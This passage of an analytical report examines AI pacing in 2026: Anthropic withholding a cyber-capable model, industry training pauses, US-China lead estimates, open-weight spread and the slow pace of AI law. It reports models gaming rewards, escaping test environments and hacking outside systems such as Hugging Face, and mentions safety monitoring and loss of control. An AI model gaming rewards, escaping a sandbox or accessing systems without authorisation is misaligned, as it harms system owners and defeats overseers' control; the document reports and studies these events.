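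Written policies are a poor guide to conduct. In the month Anthropic removed its promise to pause, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. It also began withholding the model from the public that month, which may be the most expensive safety decision it has made.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to release it publicly. The model could find previously unknown security flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software first. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi accepts Anthropic's account of the danger because the company had publicly demonstrated many of the flaws and large technology firms were cooperating. According to the same piece,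 OpenAI's GPT-2 was the only earlier model that its developer initially kept from the public altogether.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has since put the delay at four months. In a post on X quoted by Tech Trenches, he wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, this was a real sacrifice, since no leading American developer has a lead of much more than a few months. But the estimate comes from Amodei, who was defending the decision, and it depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have launched in February.

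A shortage of computing power may have made it easier for Anthropic not to offer Claude Mythos to its customers, because a company that can barely serve its existing customers gives up less by withholding a large new model. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that the shortage probably also influenced the decision. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using Claude through certain outside agent programs, and its chatbot's website had been available 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, or down for about 27 hours.

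The choice of partners fits the security explanation better, because a company that was only rationing chips would have had no particular reason to favour organisations that repair software. But both explanations can be true. If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve many customers anyway, the restriction cost it less revenue than it would have cost a company with chips to spare.

No rival held back a model in response that spring. Meta released its new model, Muse Spark, the day after Anthropic's announcement, too soon for the release to have been a reaction. Muse Spark also ranked fourth on a widely used index, so its release is weak evidence of whether Meta would have withheld a model as capable as Mythos. By August, OpenAI was also giving some models to selected partners first, but it had had security problems of its own by then, which may have been the reason.

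In 2022 Anthropic had an early version of Claude but didn't release it, partly for fear of starting an arms race, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Amodei calls that decision "very commercially expensive". The arms race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so Anthropic's restraint delayed it only until another company was ready.

OpenAI has delayed a release under similar pressure. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that in July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, in the same week that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K2. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once it is released, so OpenAI had a strong reason to wait. METR's records include a result for OpenAI's open-weight model by August 6, so the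 "indefinite" delay was short.

### The training pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

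OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. Much of the work on Astra also had to wait until staff moved it to more secure systems.

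OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" to its research without giving a total, but it does say that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, the company can therefore do only 1/1.2, or about 83%, as much of the monitored work as before. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year and then ends, so the monitoring may well slow the company's work more, depending on how much of that work it covers.

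Anthropic and OpenAI behaved more alike than their announcements suggested. On August 14, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new 186-page risk report, a contrast with OpenAI that Axios called "a bit of a script flip". But on August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it too had stopped some reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It had paused only the higher-risk tasks, and most of the training had resumed by the time of the disclosure.

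The two companies were probably responding to similar shocks rather than one following the other, since each had its own incidents to investigate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, also reports that some people in the industry credited the open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had called for a way to slow development. Because the pauses overlapped, neither company lost much ground to its closest rival.

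Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment internally. A company with no competitors would still face the difficulty of checking alignment.

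### The six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

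Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, many from the teams that build new models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and had limited internal use of one of those models. These measures did not affect the models customers were already using.

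Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project uses a model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects that this is slightly too low.

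The two figures measure different things. Anthropic could lose several weeks of its commercial lead while the dangerous capabilities arrive almost on time, because its smaller research projects continue and their discoveries can go into the later training run. Amodei expects these projects to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. He and Lifland disagree about how much of the delay research can make up for, and nobody has measured it. If Lifland is even roughly right, a legislature that needs 15 months to bring a rule into force gains almost nothing from Anthropic's six weeks, except whatever Anthropic does in that time to make its own systems safer.

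Outsiders can't check the dates. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October 26 prospectus for potential shareholders, which listed it among the risks to the business. This somewhat supports the company's account, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, and even Tech Trenches, which is sceptical, believes that Anthropic moved something.

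It is too early to know whether rivals will follow. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, as Anthropic was doing. That is a clearer case of one company matching another than any of the pauses, but giving outsiders access is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. Three days after the November announcement, Rojas wrote that OpenAI and Google were still making frequent releases.

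### Causes other than rivalry

Investor pressure could explain some of the haste and some of the caution. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's prospectus warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, so shareholders who cared only about growth would presumably want fewer of them. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this is weak evidence that investors favored caution, because a major index provider was adding the stock that same day, which forced index funds to buy. Investor pressure is also hard to separate from competition, since many investors fear that a rival will get ahead.

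Governments can also restrict a model. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to limit access to one of its models, the first such order to an AI company, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Including this case in a count of restricted releases would overstate how much companies hold back by choice.

When a company decides not to pause, honest confidence in its safeguards is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a company under competitive pressure would make the same decision. Anthropic may have believed what it said in August, that its safeguards made a full pause unnecessary. Its later account makes a sincere error plausible, because the company had spent months strengthening its security and had still overlooked tests run by third parties, where the incidents occurred. Competition can also contribute to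 this confidence by making people more willing to believe that the tests they had time for were enough.

Rivalry also gives companies some reasons to be careful. They compete for researchers, many of whom worry about safety. Freedman argued that OpenAI, which had recently lost several senior safety staff, would have lost more researchers if it hadn't paused. Customers may care too. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) notes that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. However, that dispute was not about testing or release dates.

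Amodei uses competition for hires to spread responsible practices, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is one executive's recollection, but the mechanism is believable, at least for practices that are visible to job candidates and easy to copy.

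The strategy works best for the leading company, and Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the field. Thezvi considers this a bad tradeoff because Anthropic's example draws others into both races, and in his view even the best current safety practice falls far short of what the technology requires. He adds that, by Amodei's account, a company can still set an example from second place. Amodei says only that the effect is weaker there, and whether Anthropic needs to lead at all depends on how much weaker it is.

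## How rivalry between countries and the spread of models limit the time available

The US government could order all American AI companies to slow down at once, but it has no such power over developers in China. People who would accept a slower pace at home therefore still ask how long the United States could maintain it. A common answer is that it can do so for as long as it stays ahead, which means the size of its lead limits the time available. Open-weight models also limit the time, because they eventually offer the same capabilities, and rules on the companies that first developed those capabilities can then no longer control them.

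### How long a lead lasts

Say the leader is L months ahead, meaning that the rival needs L months at its present speed to reach the point where the leader is now. If the leader slows to a fraction s of the rival's speed, the rival makes a month's progress every month and the leader makes only s. The gap therefore shrinks by 1 − s each month, and the lead lasts

L / (1 − s)

months.

| Lead at the start | Full pause (s = 0) | Half speed (s = 0.5) |
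|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |

If the leader normally progresses at its rival's speed, a lead of L months lets it fall L months behind its old schedule before the rival catches up, whether it pauses or slows down. With a three-month lead, for example, it could stop for three months or work at half speed for six, and either way it would lose three months of progress. It can only choose when to delay. If early delay is the least useful kind, as the AI Futures Project argues, the leader should save its lead until models become dangerous.

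In the faster case of the running example, a leader that used up a three-month lead would delay the dangerous capability just long enough for the legislature's rule to come first. But by then the foreign rival, which the rule wouldn't cover, would be reaching the same capability.

The formula assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. In practice, followers learn a lot from leaders. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the rival's speed comes from following the leader. If the leader stops, the rival slows to half speed and takes six months to close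 a three-month lead. The slowdown might come late, though, because a rival three months behind still has three months of the leader's work to copy.

A rival could also speed up when it sees a chance to win. If it moved at 1.5 times its usual speed while the leader went at half speed, the three-month lead would be gone in three months instead of six.

The formula also assumes that being ahead by any amount is what matters. A government that felt safe only with a two-month lead could use just one month of a three-month lead. If a short lead brings little benefit, a country could let it run out without much harm. Much of the argument over racing is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

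### How far ahead the leaders are

Most current estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can access only through the developer's service. These estimates are a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China, because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looks up when a publicly available closed model first matched a given model's score on a general index. Epoch AI does something similar with its own capability index, and its researcher Barry uses a cybersecurity version of that index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi gives a personal judgement of how well an earlier Kimi model works in practice.

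| Source | What it compares with the closed frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models' time horizons | 4.4 months |
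| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| thezvi, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

Some of the variation depends on when the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. The gap grows by one day each day until the next open-weight release and then drops, so an average like Epoch AI's is a better basis for planning than a figure from any single day.

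How far open models appear to lag depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, whether or not they mean to. Thezvi likewise thinks that Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

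All these figures also leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached a given score privately before any public model did, which would make the true gap longer. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could also be shorter.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This widely quoted comparison is harder to use for calculating the lead in months, because a percentage gap doesn't show how long the follower needs to catch up.

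The gap is probably shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In Raschka's data, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But short gaps are not new, since Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024.

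The United States can use its lead over China to allow more time for safety measures only if all its leading developers slow down. Based on Amodei's estimate of the gaps between American developers, a company that slowed down alone would probably fall behind another American company before a Chinese one caught up.

### Why less computing power hasn't meant a larger gap

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that they had too little to reach the frontier. Days later the Chinese company Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. Early assessments placed it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but below the best American models, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, credited a talented team and strong research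 with making up for much of the shortage, and pointed out that Chinese companies can also rent chips outside China.

Another reason, according to the newsletter Interconnects, is that AI use took off later in China, so developers there can put a larger share of their chips into training instead of serving customers. A country with a fifth of the computing power could do more than a fifth of the training. The shortage may hold China back more as demand there grows, or if AI agents that need a lot of computing power take over more of the research.

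The chip shortage may even speed up the spread of models. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist and former White House adviser, says Chinese companies publish their weights partly because they lack the chips to serve many users themselves. He thinks the main reason is the Chinese government's failure to see the risks. If he is right about the chips, American export controls help preserve the American lead but also shorten the time before a capability becomes available to everyone.

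### The defender's window

A pause by the leaders delays new capabilities but does little to stop existing ones from spreading, because followers keep catching up. Once a follower publishes a comparable open-weight model, rules that cover only a handful of companies can no longer contain the capability.

In cybersecurity, Lehane calls the time before this happens the "defender's window", a phrase taken from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes the window as still open. Earlier that year, OpenAI had begun releasing its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders. Since then, Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window*, various companies have released open-weight models that are "only a few months behind the frontier" in cybersecurity.

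The Chinese company Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.3, in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic tested whether the model could attack a component of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview. On this test, anyone could download a model nearly as capable as Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic's researchers also altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused fewer dangerous requests but could still do most of its normal work.

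Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would benefit from restrictions on open-weight models. But Z.ai has published the weights, so other researchers can check the results. Barry's longer gap of six to seven months comes from a broader set of cybersecurity tests, and Mythos Preview's lead may well have been larger on tasks that the Chrome test doesn't cover.

In September, Brockman predicted that many models would be able to break into a company's live systems, perhaps within six months, which would be by March 2027, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). Counting Barry's six to seven months from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face, gives a similar date of January or February 2027. It could take longer, because some of the models in that incident were unreleased and may have been further ahead.

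Whether that is enough time depends on how fast defenders can work. Brockman had an OpenAI model inspect his personal website. It found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. Repairs will take much longer at a hospital or a power company, which has to find every affected machine and make sure a fix doesn't break anything. Brockman also recommends that people review important changes.

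By late October, repair work was clearly under way. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a flood of newly disclosed security flaws that people had begun to call "Black October". Lambert sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now repairing software. The disclosures don't show that attackers did equally great damage, but they do give attackers a list of flaws to try on anyone who hasn't installed the repairs, and AI makes that cheap. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one into a working attack. This took eight hours and cost $20.40, and it required 20 minutes of a researcher's attention.

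Publishing a model's weights doesn't immediately let everyone run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's top chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the index Mozilla uses, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. Most criminals would therefore have to rent computing power, so the companies that rent it out are a possible point of control. That offers little protection against foreign governments or well-funded gangs, and the $20 attack shows that a smaller model is sometimes enough.

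The United States can't stop the spread of open-weight models alone. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. By Raschka's figures, a ban would have removed Amazon Ergo but left Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months closer to the frontier than Ergo.

### The argument that safety rules lose the race

If the lead is only a few months, any rule that slows American companies may seem reckless. President Trump put the case briefly in September 2026, while AI executives were calling for a slowdown: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also quotes him insisting that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

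Trump's policy had followed this reasoning from the start. He rescinded President Biden's safety reporting requirements soon after taking office in 2025, and six months later the White House published an action plan called "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson collect similar statements from other officials. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans dependent on Chinese AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The argument also has support among Democrats, including Senator Chuck Schumer, who has warned that a country behind in AI will fall behind everywhere. The argument hasn't prevented every safety measure, since six companies agreed to the voluntary White House Accord in the same month as Trump's remarks.

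Open-weight releases from China strengthen the political argument against slowing AI development. After Kimi K3 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks said that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. In Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick suggests that such models could make the government question whether to delay American companies with pre-release reviews. Thezvi objects that people often exaggerate how close Chinese models are to American ones to argue against any regulation.

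Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three promises in it: that speed produces a lasting lead, that deregulation produces speed, and that the result makes the country safer. He considers all three false, but the evidence is stronger against some than others.

### Whether speed produces a lasting lead

Arbel and Tokson argue that an AI race, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line, because the country with the best model has to build a better one a few months later. They also think going faster speeds up competitors, as OpenAI's o1 did, because knowledge leaks through publications, departing employees and espionage. Rivals can also train on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million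 exchanges with its models. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines, but those leads depend on factories and practical know-how that are much harder to copy.

The best reply is that AI might improve itself, and the faster progress could make a three-month lead matter more. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, a three-month lead lets the leader's models complete tasks about 1.4 times as long as the rival's models can. At the 89-day doubling time for models since 2024, the tasks are twice as long. If progress became fast enough, a lead of a few months might give the leader a quite different level of military or economic power.

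Arbel and Tokson answered in May 2026 that research usually has diminishing returns, and that chips, factories and electricity would limit AI self-improvement. METR's November findings at Anthropic have weakened their answer, but those findings are far from showing that one country could pull permanently ahead.

Short leads also complicate the critics' argument. If China is always a few months behind, the United States gains little by sacrificing safety to stay ahead, but it also has only a few months to spend on safety before China catches up.

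### How much safety rules slow developers down

Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up development by reducing legal uncertainty, and he points out that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This is reasonable evidence about testing and reporting requirements, but it is much less useful for judging a rule meant to slow development, because such a rule fails if development continues at the same speed.

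Suppose a law required every American developer to monitor all its work as OpenAI now monitors some of its models. If that left about 83% of each developer's computing power for development, and speed fell in proportion, a three-month lead would last 3 / (1 − 0.83), or about 18 months, and a six-month lead about three years. A rule that slowed developers by 5% would use up a three-month lead in five years.

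Trump's argument is strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but much weaker against ordinary safety requirements. Supporters could reply that small delays add up, and that the monitoring rule would use up two months of a three-month lead every year, which is not a small delay. But they would have to show that a particular rule causes that much delay, not just that there is a race.

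### Whether winning makes a country safer

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously also want the United States to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" part of it to get safety right, for instance by doing extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage. This is probably the strongest argument for racing, because on this view moving fast now leaves time to be careful later.

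How much a pause for safety research would reduce the hazard depends on how large the developer's lead is at the time. At the rate of learning in Gan's model, three months of safety research would cut the later hazard to about 77% of what it would have been, and six months to about 60%. A developer that paused could learn faster than the model assumes by moving more people and chips to safety, but nobody has measured how much three months of concentrated work would achieve.

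Rendall and colleagues object on political grounds that a government that has raced ahead may not want to use its lead for safety. They see little concern for alignment in the Trump administration's pursuit of AI dominance. They also doubt that China would do nothing while the United States built a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and then accept American terms. An American monopoly could also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

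They list three dangers of racing: a rival may win anyway, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI. They are fairly measured about war, noting that neither country would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival over data centres and that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the risk.

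Loss of control is the hardest of the three for advocates of racing to answer, because a country gains nothing by winning if it can't control what it has built. But they can reply that if China continues, American restraint doesn't remove this danger and may only change which country causes the disaster. Firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues race for this reason. Much therefore depends on whether China is really racing.

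### What China is doing and what the two countries might agree

Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that neither China nor the United States has adopted the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. Chinese companies regularly publish the weights of their best models, which fits this view, since a government that regarded the models as decisive weapons would be unlikely to let its rivals download them.

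The American lead shrinks at the same rate, however, whether Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence or just to sell a good product. China's intentions matter more for what happens if the United States slows down. A government that isn't racing has less reason to exploit a pause and may be more willing to join one. Both groups of critics warn that American talk of a race could convince Chinese leaders that they have to compete.

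In autumn 2026, Rendall and colleagues still discussed limits on superintelligence as proposals. They write that some countries have given assurances about keeping people in charge of nuclear launch decisions, but doubt that every nuclear power would honor them in a crisis. They leave open whether anyone could verify an agreement on AI development and whether governments would accept the necessary monitoring. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail, because it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it.

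Even a verified agreement might not last. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors who count large data centres would then miss some of these projects.

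## How long governments take and how critics judge them

Whether a lead of a few months leaves enough time for a safety measure depends on how fast governments work. The examples so far have used an invented legislature that needs 15 months to bring a rule into force. Real AI laws have taken from eight months to more than six years, and the fastest one postponed other rules.

### From proposal to enforcement

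Even after a law is proposed, adopted and in force, companies may still be free to ignore it. In EU law, entry into force often only starts a transition period, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The table therefore also gives the date from which regulators can enforce each measure. The EU dates come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and those for California's law, SB 53, from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

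| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Enforceable from | Months from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 21, 2021 | May 21, 2024 | August 1, 2024 | August 2, 2026 | 63 |
| EU AI Act, rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | April 21, 2021 | May 21, 2024 | August 1, 2024 | December 2, 2027 | 79 |
| EU law postponing the high-risk rules | November 2025 | June 29, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | 8 |
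| California's SB 53 | January 7, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | 22 |
| Trahan–Obernolte testing bill, US Congress | April 2026 | No vote by late September 2026 | – | – | – |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | – | Signed September 29, 2026 | First deadline December 31, 2026 | Never (voluntary) | 3, from signing |
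| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Talks began in 2013 | Decision to start drafting, November 21, 2026 | – | – | More than 150 so far |

In the faster case of the running example, a dangerous capability is 12.6 months away. A legislature working at California's pace would be about three weeks early, and one working at New York's pace would be nine months late.

Even these figures understate how long governments take, because they count from a formal proposal, not from when someone recognised the problem. SB 53 had a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. California took about 23 months counting from the introduction of SB 1047.

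The UN talks on autonomous weapons are the slowest case by far. *The Science Diplomat* reported in November 2026 that, after 13 years of discussion, governments had agreed to start developing rules, and that experts have two more years to write a text, which may not be legally binding. These talks are a poor basis for predicting how long AI safety measures in general will take, because autonomous weapons differ from frontier models and the negotiators include the countries that make the weapons. But treaties that need the consent of every major power may be similarly slow.

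### What the White House Accord requires

The Accord is the quickest measure in the table and also the weakest. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) made voluntary commitments to President Trump. According to a Reuters report of December 3, they have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 93 days after the signing. The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors would check against are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after that deadline.

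No company breaks the law by missing either date. The Accord also doesn't limit the speed of research, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

Voluntary agreements can also run out. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, gives the example of a pledge to reduce AI's risks to elections, which leading AI companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in 2024. It expired at the end of that year, and there was no effort to replace it at the next conference.

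### Five years to enforce the EU AI Act

The 63 months that the EU needed for its rules on general-purpose models break down as follows:

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| From the proposal to a common position among member governments | 19.5 |
| From that position to a deal with the European Parliament | 12 |
| From the deal to entry into force | 8 |
| From entry into force to enforcement | 24 |

More than a third of the time passed after the law entered into force. The EU chose this delay to give companies and regulators time to prepare, so faster negotiations would not have removed it.

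Counting from 2021 is a little unfair, though, because the original proposal was about specific uses of AI, and lawmakers added general-purpose models during the negotiations. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 made such models a political concern. Counting from then, the EU took 44 months to get enforceable rules, which is still nearly three times as long as the invented legislature took.

The Act's best-known delay affects a different set of rules, those for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed those for AI built into products such as medical devices, to August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to missing technical standards and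 the late creation of national authorities.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. Companies that follow an official standard can presume they comply with the law, so without standards each company must work out for itself what the law requires.

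This postponement matters less for frontier models than the headlines suggested. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. They require developers of the most advanced models to address risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Since August 2, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from these developers, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

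The AI Office used its new powers within four weeks of receiving them. It sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of those companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29. One set of questions covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

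By mid-October the EU had its first hard case, an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act generally exempts research and tests before a model's release in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. This is the pacing problem in its original form, since after five years the EU had enforceable rules that may not cover the first serious incident.

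### How California acted faster

SB 53 did not really become a frontier safety bill until six months after it was introduced. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener rewrote it in July 2025, after an expert report that Governor Newsom had commissioned recommended more transparency from AI developers. The legislative record dates Wiener's amendments to July 8, and Newsom signed the bill 83 days later.

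The rewrite made the bill more controversial. The state Senate had passed the earlier version 37 to 0. It passed the final version 29 to 8, and the Assembly passed it 59 to 7. In September, near the end of the session, lawmakers suspended procedural rules on three days to pass the bill.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, creates a way to report critical safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties (California Governor's Office, 2025, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*). Winshell (2025) writes in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill before it became law, including its provisions on safety and liability. A law that mostly requires companies to disclose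 what they already do is easier to pass in 83 days than one that makes them do something new, so a rule that requires testing or limits development would probably take longer than California's 12 months.

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The law requires developers to publish a safety framework, but publishing one doesn't make a test environment secure. An earlier start date for SB 53 would hardly have helped, though a stricter law might have prevented the escape.

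California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then relied on older law. His office had served OpenAI with a subpoena by the end of September, and it sued the company on November 16, about four months after the incident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development first. No court has ruled on his claims yet, and a ruling may take years.

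### Where the time goes

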